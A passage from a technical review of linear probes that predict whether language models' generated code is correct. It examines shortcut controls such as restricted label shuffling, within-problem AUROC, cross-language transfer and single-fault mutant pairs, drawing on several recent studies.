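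Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The length probe is a counterexample if the control labels are shuffled across all programs. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) makes a similar mistake with medical questions. Its probes had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 across layers with shuffled ones. The study concludes that the probes detect correctness, "not spurious structure in the hidden states", but a probe that only detected whether a question was easy would show the same drop.

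*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) interprets its label shuffle more carefully, as a test of whether a score depends on how labels correspond to hidden states or could arise from label balance and the fitting procedure alone. Shuffling also breaks any link between labels and length, so the control can't separate the effect of length from that of correctness.

Shuffling the labels is still a useful check on the procedure. In the medical study, the best layer for each combination of model and writing style averaged between 0.54 and 0.58 with shuffled labels, and one reached 0.622. The real scores were well above this, so choosing the best layer can't explain them, but it could explain a score of 0.60 from a probe selected the same way.

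A control that gives each example a random label can also miss a dependence on names. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) trained probes to predict the type of a function's argument, such as integer or string, from the hidden states of code models. Their control gave each token its own random label and scored near chance. They considered it a reasonable substitute for Hewitt and Liang's version because they had randomised the names and values in every program.

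Giving variables names that suggested the wrong type reduced selectivity from 86 points to 64 for CodeLlama-7B on Python with type annotations. The probe still did far better than chance, but the hidden states it used clearly depended on names as well as types. The control had been near chance all along, so only the renaming test revealed the dependence on names.

### Shuffling within groups

The last row of the length table shows how to make shuffling sensitive to a suspected shortcut. If researchers shuffle labels only among programs of the same length, short programs keep their higher pass rate and the length probe still scores 0.80, so its selectivity is zero. Statisticians call this a restricted permutation. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) explains that it preserves the part of the relationship between features and labels that comes from the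 shortcut. Researchers can control for two shortcuts at once by shuffling within each combination, such as long Python programs or short Java ones.

A high score on this control doesn't prove that the original probe used length. In the invented example, 68% of programs would keep their original label on average, because most programs of a given length share a label. A probe that detected only correctness would therefore have an AUROC of 0.68 on the shuffled labels. Its perfect score on the real labels distinguishes it from the length probe.

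To shuffle labels only among programs of similar length, researchers must first divide the programs into length bands. Wide bands leave differences in length that the probe can use, while narrow bands leave few programs whose labels can be swapped. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of content filters, uses ten bands of prompt length, then repeats the test with five and twenty and calls a result unstable if the conclusion changes. The test keeps the trained probe fixed and shuffles only the test labels, which takes less compute than retraining the probe for every shuffle.

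Code data are also grouped by problem, so researchers can test for problem recognition by giving all candidates for a problem the same random label. If the training and test sets share no problems, the probe should score at chance. A higher score would suggest that candidates for the same problem are in both sets. Shuffling each candidate's label separately would not detect this overlap, because candidates for the same problem would get unrelated labels. Neither control detects a problem that appears under two names, since each name would get its own random label.

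If functions from one repository appear in both the training and test sets, giving each repository a random label shows how well the probe can recognise the repository and memorise its label. But with few repositories, the control may not be very informative. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) had this problem with brain recordings grouped by patient. A probe for telling two forms of dementia apart scored 0.670, while shuffling diagnoses between patients gave an average of 0.517, with a standard deviation of 0.106. The scores varied so much between shuffles that the gap could still be due to chance (p = 0.099).

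### Position in a chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) uses separate controls for recognising a position and for using its success rate. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. Each model wrote out its reasoning step by step. The researchers then copied single hidden states from that reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A state counted as "recovering" if copying it led to the right answer, and a linear probe had to predict which states were recovering.

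Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control for this shortcut gave all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomized which questions succeeded. The data were split by question, and the control probes were trained in the same way as the real ones.

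| Average over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against random labels per position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against shuffling within each position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The scores of about 0.6 with one random label per position show that the hidden states contain some information about position. The lower scores after shuffling within each position show that this information helps little in predicting recovery. Position therefore explains only a small part of the real probes' performance, which is a much stronger result than a drop to chance after an ordinary shuffle.

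The averages obscure one failure, on a task about judging causes, where Qwen's probe had an AUROC of only 0.524 and selectivity of −0.021 against random labels per position and 0.042 against shuffling within each position. Neither control covers some shortcuts. For example, a probe that detected easy questions would still look selective, because shuffling within a position exchanges labels between questions and so breaks any link between recovery and how easy a question is.

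### The history of a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model in a loop that lets it read files, edit code and run tests. Its hidden states can reflect everything that has happened so far, which gives a probe many possible shortcuts. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) probed two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, as they worked on real software projects from SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The agents made up to ten attempts at each task, for a total of 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps.

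After every edit, Silva and colleagues recorded whether the program parsed or compiled, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether the agent had broken a test that used to pass. Each label stayed in force until the next edit. They trained a logistic regression for each label at five layers and kept all runs of the same task in the same part of the data. These are the AUROCs at the best layer:

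| Label | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.587 | 0.737 | 0.571 | 0.779 |
| Passes all tests | 0.828 | 0.832 | 0.727 | 0.732 |
| Fewer failing tests | 0.808 | 0.841 | 0.708 | 0.722 |
| Broke a passing test | 0.721 | 0.792 | 0.678 | 0.745 |

Every probe that Silva and colleagues report scored between 0.500 and 0.507 with permuted labels. They take this to confirm that the signal comes from the hidden states and not from probe capacity. That inference is fair, but the signal could still be a record of what the agent has done.

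Step number is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. Two of the labels are negative by definition before the first edit, because the program can't yet have fewer failing tests than at the start or have broken one. The original program also normally fails the benchmark's tests, because the task is to fix it. Suppose half the hidden states come before the first edit, and half of the later ones belong to a correct program. A probe that detected only whether the agent had made an edit would have an AUROC of 0.83. These shares are invented, so the match with Qwen's results is a coincidence, but the example shows how strong this shortcut could be. Late in a run, a higher step number may instead predict failure, since earlier work that Silva and colleagues cite found that failed runs tend to be longer.

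Test output could also explain a probe's accuracy. Once the agent has run tests, their results are in its context, and later hidden states can reflect a message such as "3 failed". The agent's tests may differ from the benchmark's, but the results will often agree. A probe that detected this message wouldn't show that the model had evaluated the code itself.

Permuting the labels breaks their links with step number, earlier edits and test output, so probes that relied on any of these would also fall to chance. Silva and colleagues report no baseline built from these features and no control that shuffles labels within steps, but they do test whether probes trained on one benchmark work on the other. Qwen's best transferred probes for passing all tests still reached 0.767 and 0.781. This makes a shortcut specific to one benchmark less likely, but a shortcut common to both could also transfer,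 since both benchmarks used the same agent software and had the agent edit code and run tests.

The probes that predict whether a program compiles may rely on a shortcut, recognising the programming language. SWE-Bench Pro includes several languages with different kinds of compilation failure, and Laguna's probe already scored 0.760 there at the first layer, compared with 0.779 at its best. When the researchers moved these probes to Verified, whose programs are mostly Python that compiles, their scores fell close to chance. Silva and colleagues attribute the drop to the different failure rates of the two benchmarks, which is compatible with the language shortcut.

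The study's most striking claim is that the hidden states predict the results of edits the agent hasn't made yet. For Laguna, the AUROC for passing all tests fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 on Verified when the probe had to predict 25 steps ahead, and from about 0.82 to 0.65 on Pro. But Laguna's runs had a median of only two edits on Verified and four on Pro, and labels carry over between edits, so the label several steps ahead is often the current one. At 50 steps, the AUROC was still about 0.60 on Pro, which could reflect the task's difficulty rather than a plan for a particular edit.

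Existing methods could test several of these explanations. Researchers could shuffle labels only among hidden states at the same step, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did for positions in a chain of thought. They could also swap whole label sequences between runs. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this on short artificial sequences, and its control probes get the same score that position alone would give. To control for test output, researchers could use only hidden states between an edit and the next test run, when the context contains no results for the new program. For predictions about the future, they could count only cases where the agent makes another edit before the predicted step and the label changes.

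## Is the probe judging the program or recognising the problem?

A probe that detects only how hard a problem is can get a high pooled AUROC, because nearly all the pairs in that measure compare candidates for different problems. Within-problem AUROC uses only pairs of candidates for the same problem, one that passed and one that failed.

Suppose a model writes ten candidates for each of two problems. Nine pass for problem A and one passes for problem B. A probe gives every candidate for A a score of 0.9 and every candidate for B a score of 0.1. The ten passes and ten failures make 100 pairs:

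| Pass from | Failure from | Pairs | Ranked correctly (ties as half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 81 | 81 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 |
| A | A | 9 | 4.5 |
| B | B | 9 | 4.5 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the within-problem AUROC is 0.5 because all 18 pairs within a problem are ties. This probe would be very good at finding problems that need attention, but it would not help choose among a problem's candidate programs.

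Within-problem pairs make up 18% of the total here, but their share shrinks as problems are added. With N problems and the same number of candidates for each, their share is at most 1/N. In a test set of 200 problems, a probe that improved from guessing to perfect ranking on those pairs alone would raise the pooled AUROC by at most 0.0025.

Within-problem AUROC covers only problems the model solves some of the time, because a problem whose candidates all pass or all fail contributes no pairs. The comparisons may also be harder, since a failed attempt at a problem the model often solves is probably a near miss. The measure also requires several candidates per problem. Di Cicco's study used one attempt per task, so its AUROC of 0.88 is based entirely on paired attempts at two different problems.

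### Two models and their own candidates

Campos and colleagues report both measures for two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten candidate programs for every problem in LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. It then received each problem again with each candidate and had to answer, with the single token "Yes" or "No", whether the program was correct. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of passing programs they accepted and the share of failing programs they rejected, was only 57% to 74%, where guessing gives 50%.

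The study compares six predictors of correctness:

| Predictor | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Output confidence | The probability the model gives to its answer |
| EigenScore | How widely the hidden states of a problem's candidates are spread |
| Probe | The hidden state at the end of the judging prompt |
| LAT | The main direction in which passing and failing candidates for the same problem differ |
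| Counterfactual simulation | What happens when part of that hidden state is copied into runs on 16 other candidates |
| Value probe | Only the part of the hidden state that counterfactual simulation copies |

The researchers kept all candidates for a problem in the same part of the data and repeated everything on three splits of the problems. For comparisons between languages, they used 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, and never trained on a problem in one language and tested on it in another.

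They also trained the same kind of probe on hidden states from when the model was writing the candidate, before anyone asked it for a judgment. These are the AUROCs for whether the program passes, measured separately in each language and then averaged:

| Hidden state | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
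| Last token of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| End of the judging prompt | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the three pooled scores are effectively equal, since repeated runs of the same configuration differed by up to 0.02. The first probe ran before the model had written any code, and it scored about the same as the probe on the finished program (0.895). The 0.895 therefore does not show that the model represents whether its code is correct.

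The prompt-final probe's within-problem AUROC should be exactly 0.5, because all candidates for a problem share the prompt and so get the same score. The small departures from 0.5 probably come from rounding differences between runs, which break the ties arbitrarily, so they are a useful indication of noise. The judging-pass probe's AUROC of 0.553 isn't far above that of the prompt-final probe, which has no information about the program.

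At the last code token, Qwen3-Coder's within-problem AUROC of 0.620 suggests that the hidden state does contain something about the individual program.

The results for gpt-oss look quite different. The prompt alone gives 0.720, the program adds about 0.14, and the within-problem scores of 0.772 and 0.781 show that these probes do distinguish candidates. But when Campos and colleagues tested the probes on a language they had not been trained on, the within-problem scores fell to 0.609 for the judging prompt and 0.623 for the last code token. A drop this large suggests that much of the signal was specific to one language. The study doesn't identify the cue, which might be, for instance, a typical compilation error or a formatting habit that goes with failure.

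### How the score changes with the token

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* compares token positions on four models, also with ten candidates per problem and a split by problem. Its probes were boosted decision trees on the last layer's hidden states. These are pooled AUROCs on LiveCodeBench. For the last column, the probe received one randomly chosen token per candidate, taken from anywhere between the start of the code and the end of the answer:

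| Model | First token of the answer | First code token | Last code token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.863 | 0.880 | 0.903 | 0.820 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.721 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.798 | 0.829 | 0.891 | 0.744 |
| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.771 |

At the first token of the answer, the model has processed little beyond the prompt. A probe at that token already achieves 76% to 90% of the improvement over guessing that a probe achieves at the last code token. This is consistent with the Qwen3-Coder result above and extends it to other models, though less strongly for GPT-OSS and Nemotron.

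For GPT-OSS, the probe's pooled AUROC rises by 0.08 between the first token of the answer and the first code token, then doesn't rise further over the code itself. GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, so it may have worked through much of the problem by the time it starts the program. That reasoning differs between attempts at the same problem, so the hidden state at the first code token could contain information about how a particular attempt is going. A within-problem AUROC would show whether it does, but the comparison of positions uses only pooled AUROC.

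The gains at the last code token are hard to interpret for the same reason. They could come from information about whether the program is correct, or from the program's length, which isn't available to the model at the start.

The thesis concludes from the random-token results that correctness information is spread across many positions, but information about the problem would be too. For all four models, the random-token probe scored lower than the probe at the first token of the answer, so these results give little reason to think that the random-token probe was using the program.

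On BigCodeBench, every score was lower, and token position had a different effect. With the shorter prompt version, moving from the first token of the answer to the last code token raised Olmo's AUROC from 0.629 to 0.731 and Qwen3-Coder's from 0.646 to 0.684, but did not raise GPT-OSS's. No position is best for every model and task, so a study that tests only one may miss the strongest signal.

### A change of language or benchmark

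A probe that has learned what makes a program correct should keep working in a new language. Campos and colleagues checked this by training each predictor on one language and testing it on another. The table shows pooled AUROCs for program correctness, averaged over the languages. EigenScore is missing because it gives one score to a whole problem.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
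|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

Output confidence requires no labelled examples, so it doesn't depend on a training language, and its performance barely changes. The probe's lead over it shrinks from 0.119 to 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder, a difference that is no longer statistically significant, and from 0.163 to 0.002 for gpt-oss.

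Even these scores overstate how well the predictors judge individual programs. In a new language, every method had a within-problem AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 for both models. Output confidence was the best method for Qwen3-Coder, at 0.629. In the separate comparison of token positions, Qwen3-Coder's judging-pass probe scored only 0.540 under the same language shift, so differences of a few hundredths between these figures aren't reliable.

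Probes transferred between benchmarks better than one might expect. A Qwen3-Coder probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.688 for one trained on BigCodeBench itself. A probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.844 for one trained there and 0.815 for output confidence. Campos and colleagues attribute the transfer largely to the predictors detecting which problems are difficult. The thesis reports similar transfer with its own probes and interprets it as a sign that they had detected aspects of correctness common to both benchmarks. The low within-problem scores make problem difficulty the more likely explanation, although neither study reports within-problem AUROC for probes tested on a benchmark they weren't trained on.

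Campos and colleagues also trained the predictors on a second task, predicting whether the model's Yes or No verdict was right. A verdict on a faulty program is right if the model rejected it. Predictors trained on Qwen3-Coder's LiveCodeBench verdicts scored between 0.453 and 0.485 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing. One reason may be that Qwen3-Coder accepted 72% of its BigCodeBench candidates when only 40% passed, so its acceptances were wrong much more often there than on LiveCodeBench.

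In a new language, verdict prediction worked better, and the value probe was the most robust method for Qwen3-Coder. Its score fell from 0.758 to 0.728, while the ordinary probe's fell from 0.761 to 0.668. The value probe uses only six directions in the hidden state. The researchers searched for directions along which copying the hidden-state values from one candidate's run into another's would make the model give the first candidate's verdict.

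A probe with six inputs has fewer ways to overfit, but that doesn't explain why it transfers better. As a control, Campos and colleagues trained the same probe on three random sets of six directions. On new languages, these scored only 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned directions.

For gpt-oss, at the layers where copying changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, the learned directions predicted whether the verdict was right no better than random ones. Directions can therefore control the model's answer without containing information about whether that answer is right. For Qwen3-Coder, all the trained methods had within-problem AUROCs of 0.616 to 0.618 in a new language, so the value probe's advantage came mainly from identifying problems on which the model is an unreliable judge.

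### Is difficulty a kind of self-knowledge?

A probe that recognises problems can still reveal something about the model. Different models fail on different problems, so if a model's hidden states predict which problems it will fail, they contain information about that model's own abilities. A low within-problem AUROC does not count against this claim, because the claim is about problems rather than individual programs.

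Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, make the case for it. They trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict success on maths and coding problems, and compared them with two baselines that use only the prompt, word count and TF-IDF. For LiveCodeBench, a problem counted as solved if at least one of five attempts passed. These are the AUROCs for three of the models:

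| Model | Problems solved | Probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probes substantially outperform the length baseline, though not both baselines as the abstract says. TF-IDF comes within 0.06 of the probes for the first two models and beats the probe for the third. The 3B model solved about 48 of the 341 test problems, so even its probe's lead of 0.05 over TF-IDF could partly be luck. The words in a problem statement evidently reveal a good deal about whether these models will solve it. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probes scored only 0.67 to 0.71, against 0.60 to 0.64 for length. The study didn't test LiveCodeBench's difficulty tiers as a baseline.

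Its more interesting evidence comes from mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, each with a difficulty rating calculated from how students had performed on it. They trained one set of probes to predict this human difficulty and another to predict how often the model itself succeeded. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means that the predicted order is perfect and 0 that it is unrelated to the true one:

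| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, TF-IDF | Model's success rate, probe | Model's success rate, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is much easier to predict from the hidden states than the model's own success is. As GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, the correlation between the probe's predictions of its success and human difficulty fell, from about 0.65 with low reasoning to about 0.45 with high. At every reasoning level, the probe predicted whether a majority vote over five of the model's answers would be right better than the human ratings did. GPT-OSS also wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even ones it reliably solved.

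The fall from 0.58 to 0.40 may come from the success rates rather than from a loss of information in the hidden states. The rates for GPT-OSS came from only five attempts per problem, and with high reasoning it solved most problems, so many problems would have had the same rate. Such ties and noise lower the correlation that any predictor can achieve.

These results support a model-specific notion of difficulty, at least in maths. They also complicate the use of difficulty tiers as a baseline for code. The tiers reflect which problems are hard for people, so a probe could beat that baseline by tracking which are hard for the model, without detecting anything about the program.

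### Predicting one model's success from another

A signal can differ from human difficulty and still not be specific to the model. Other language models may fail on the same problems, and their hidden states may predict the first model's success as well as its own do. Researchers can test this by training two probes to predict the same model's success, one on that model's hidden states and the other on a different model's.

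*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than other models' hidden states do. It used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems, with probes on the last token of the question. On the full test sets, a model's own states generally had no advantage. Gemma's states did have an advantage in predicting its own correctness on factual questions, but they were usually also the best of the other models' states for predicting Qwen's and Llama's. This suggests that Gemma represents the questions better in general, so anyone who runs this control should also swap which model supplies the hidden states and which model's correctness is predicted.

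Ashuach and colleagues suspected that a private signal might be hidden by how often the models agree, which was on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose two models each solve half of 100 problems:

| | Second model solves it | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| First model solves it | 40 | 10 |
| First model fails | 10 | 40 |

Knowing only whether the second model had solved each problem was enough to predict the first model's results with an AUROC of 0.80. A probe on the second model's hidden states can therefore do well by predicting whether the second model would solve the problem.

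To remove this help, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions but tested them only where the two models' results differed. On factual questions, each model's own hidden states then had a small but significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. When they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as another source of hidden states, the advantage for the three original models was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew toward the later ones. There was no advantage on maths problems.

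This test puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. In the example, the second model's result is the opposite of the first's on all 20 disagreements, so information about the second model's success, which helped before, now favours the wrong prediction. This could partly explain the advantage of a model's own hidden states on factual questions. The lack of an advantage in maths is more persuasive, because the other models' hidden states did about as well despite the handicap.

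Ashuach and colleagues didn't test code. Contest problems seem closer to maths, where difficulty depended mostly on the problem. BigCodeBench may be closer to factual recall, since success there can depend on whether a particular model has learned how a library function works. If so, a model's own hidden states would be more likely to have an advantage on BigCodeBench.

For code, a simpler version of the control is to run several other models on the same problems and use the share of their candidates that pass as a difficulty score. This score is finer than three tiers and doesn't use the results of the model under study. Researchers can then train a classifier on both the score and that model's prompt-final state, and check how much the state improves on the score alone. If it adds nothing, the probe is detecting which problems are hard for language models in general. Generating and testing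 code from every model would be impractical in a monitor, but that doesn't matter for a control.

### Which measure for which use

A team that can run full tests on only some of its generated code needs to know where failures are likely. A probe that recognises hard problems helps with that, so pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure. If the team makes one decision per problem, it can instead measure how well the probe predicts whether a problem is solved. Campos and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least half of its candidates passed. On this task, Qwen3-Coder's probe had an AUROC of 0.911 in the language it was trained on and 0.803 in a new one. EigenScore, which was designed to work at the level of problems, scored 0.528 in both cases.

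The prompt-final state may even be the best choice for this purpose, because a team can use it before paying to generate any code. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes on this state to send each maths problem to one of five combinations of model and reasoning level, weighing the predicted chance of success against the cost. On one benchmark, this matched the most expensive option's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost.

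A probe that tracks only problem difficulty can't help choose among candidate programs for the same problem, so a probe meant for that use needs to be evaluated with within-problem AUROC. Bui and colleagues' classifier improved this choice, so it must have been somewhat able to compare programs for the same problem, which its accuracy and F1 scores couldn't show.

A study that claims the model represents whether its program is correct also needs within-problem evidence and a count of the problems with mixed results. Campos and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole problems, because ten candidates for one problem aren't independent observations.

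A probe can still achieve a high within-problem AUROC by using a shortcut in the program itself, such as its length. Computing the length and TF-IDF baselines within problems would reveal this. Researchers can control for more differences by introducing a fault into a correct program, so that the two versions differ in little else.

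## Does the signal survive when correct and faulty programs differ only in the fault?

Two programs for the same problem usually differ in many ways besides correctness, and a probe can learn any difference that recurs across problems. Controlled pairs remove most of these differences by matching a correct program with a faulty one that differs, as far as possible, only in the fault. In the most direct test so far, a probe trained on controlled pairs was worse at judging ordinary programs than one trained on ordinary pairs. It should have been at least as good if the model represents correctness itself.

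### Reference solutions against failed attempts

Problem 121 in HumanEval asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, use it to illustrate their method, which contrasts the benchmark's reference solution with a language model's failed attempt:

| | Failed attempt | Reference solution |
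|---|---|---|
| Positions visited | odd | even |
| Structure | loop with a running total | `sum` over a one-line comprehension |
| Names | `sum_of_odd_elements`, `i` | `idx`, `x` |
| Test for an odd number | `% 2 != 0` | `% 2 == 1` |

Only the first row explains why the attempt fails.

They applied the method to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, they subtracted one program's last-token hidden state from the other's, then found the direction along which these differences varied most. A new program's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction, so the direction works as a simple linear probe. Campos and colleagues also tested this method, called LAT.

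The test was to choose the correct program from four, so chance accuracy was 25%. The correct program was always the reference solution, and the other three were failed attempts by other language models. With directions fitted on problems from the same benchmark, accuracy was 50% to 56% on BigCodeBench and 41% to 61% on HumanEval, depending on the model.

Another result from the same test shows how much the two sources of code differ. When Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues chose the program with the highest average token probability under the model, they got the correct one only 5% to 6% of the time on BigCodeBench, far below chance. On about 94% of problems, at least one failed attempt was more probable than the reference solution. Ruling out the most probable program and guessing among the rest would therefore be right about 31% of the time, without judging whether the code works.

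Their second experiment removed the difference in authorship. Each model wrote ten candidates per problem, and the direction fitted on that benchmark ranked them. These are the percentages of problems for which the top-ranked candidate was correct:

| Model | HumanEval, random choice | HumanEval, direction | BigCodeBench, random choice | BigCodeBench, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 38.0 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
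| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.5 | 85.1 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| CodeLlama | 35.5 | 35.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| OpenCoder | 76.9 | 63.6 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

On BigCodeBench, the direction did slightly worse than random choice for all four models. Each difference is three to eight of 367 problems, all of which three larger models had failed, so this is weak evidence that the direction was harmful. But the direction showed no sign of the large advantage it had when the correct program came from a different source. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder's direction beat random choice by 21 points, which an authorship cue can't explain, while OpenCoder's did 13 points worse than random choice.

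Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues leave open whether the models understand the logic of the code or recognise surface patterns that go with correctness.

### Pairs with a single fault

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, took up that question with the same four models and two benchmarks. They built controlled pairs in four steps:

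1. Make one small edit to a reference solution, using one of 20 rules. The edited program is called a mutant.
2. Run the benchmark's tests and keep the mutant only if it fails.
3. Have a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rewrite the mutant without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables.
4. Run the rewritten program and keep it only if it fails in the same way as the mutant.

The rules include changing `a + b` to `a - b`, `==` to `!=` or `and` to `or`, replacing a constant, deleting a statement, and returning `None` instead of a value. A type check blocks edits that would only cause a trivial crash, such as subtracting one string from another. Step 2 matters because some edits don't change what a program does, and those mutants would be mislabeled. The process left 27,928 mutants and 9,585 rewrites for BigCodeBench, and 4,566 mutants and 1,262 rewrites for HumanEval.

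Ribeiro and colleagues then fitted directions on these pairs by subtracting the average hidden state of the faulty programs from the average for the correct ones. In a separate comparison of 576 configurations, this simple method generally did better than the one in the earlier study. The results below are averages over the four models, two ways of reading the hidden states (at the last token or averaged over the program) and several prompt wordings.

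On controlled pairs from problems not used for fitting, the direction fitted on mutants scored 83.3% for BigCodeBench and 71.6% for HumanEval. The researchers then had it choose the correct program from four, using the same reference solutions and failed attempts as in the earlier study:

| Direction fitted on | BigCodeBench (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, same benchmark | 56.7 | 52.8 |
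| Ordinary pairs from MBPP+, an easier benchmark | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Problems and solutions invented by a model | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| Mutants, same benchmark | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Mutants and rewrites, same benchmark | 19.0 | 48.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The 83.3% and 56.7% aren't directly comparable, because the held-out test used one mutant per problem, so guessing should give 50% there. A direction that ranks the correct program above any one faulty program 83.3% of the time would rank it above three faulty programs about 58% of the time if the comparisons were independent, and somewhat more often in practice because all three involve the same correct program. The mutant direction is therefore about as good on mutant pairs as the ordinary direction is on ordinary programs. Even so, the drop to 19.6% is large.

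Some of the drop on BigCodeBench comes from the choice of layer. The researchers had selected the layer that best separated held-out controlled pairs, but that layer worked poorly on ordinary programs. Selecting the layer on a separate portion of the benchmark raised the score from 19.6% to 32.9%, still 24 points below the ordinary direction. Even with the best layer for the test set, which researchers couldn't know in advance, the mutant direction reached only 36.8%, against 61.6% for the ordinary one. The choice of layer hardly mattered on HumanEval.

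The result also doesn't depend on how Ribeiro and colleagues fitted the direction. Fitting it with the earlier study's method gave 20.0% on BigCodeBench. Using every mutant instead of one per problem raised the score on held-out pairs to 85.9% but left the score on ordinary programs at 19.1%, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the result.

Adding the rewrites changed little, so they conclude that the direction doesn't seem to depend on surface features such as names. But they rewrote only the mutants and left the correct programs in their original form. Every rewritten program was therefore faulty, and signs of rewriting could have become a new shortcut. Rewriting the correct programs too, and keeping those that still pass, would prevent this.

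### Why the direction might not transfer

One explanation is that the ordinary direction relies on incidental differences between correct and faulty programs, such as authorship. If so, it should do badly on controlled pairs, which lack those differences. Ribeiro and colleagues report how well mutant directions do on ordinary programs, but not how well ordinary directions do on mutants. The second result is probably the most informative one missing from the study.

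The BigCodeBench results fit this explanation well. The two directions that beat guessing came from pairs of a reference solution and a model's failed attempt. The others all scored about 20%, and they came from pairs without that difference in authorship or pairs with only a rewritten mutant on the faulty side. The ordinary direction also lost its advantage when it ranked candidates written by a single author.

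On HumanEval, incidental differences can't fully explain the signal. The mutant direction was learned from programs that did not differ in authorship, and it still identified the correct program 47.6% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the ordinary direction.

Mutants may also differ from the mistakes that models make, in which case the mutant direction would detect real faults, but of a kind that rarely occurs in the test. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) examined 557 incorrect solutions that language models wrote for HumanEval problems. Some contained several errors, and others were wrong in their whole approach to the task. A single edit to a correct program won't often produce errors like these.

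This could explain the difference between the benchmarks. The failed attempt at problem 121 starts its loop at 1 instead of 0. Replacing a constant makes the same sort of change, and it was the most common edit for HumanEval. The failed attempts on BigCodeBench came from GPT-4o and two other capable models, and may more often involve a misused library or a missed requirement. The 83.3% on held-out pairs shows that the mutants contain a consistent signal, but not that they are realistic.

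More realistic faults should transfer better if this explanation is right. Some of the same researchers have released 1,217 pairs in which a language model inserted the error, so a first test would need little new data.

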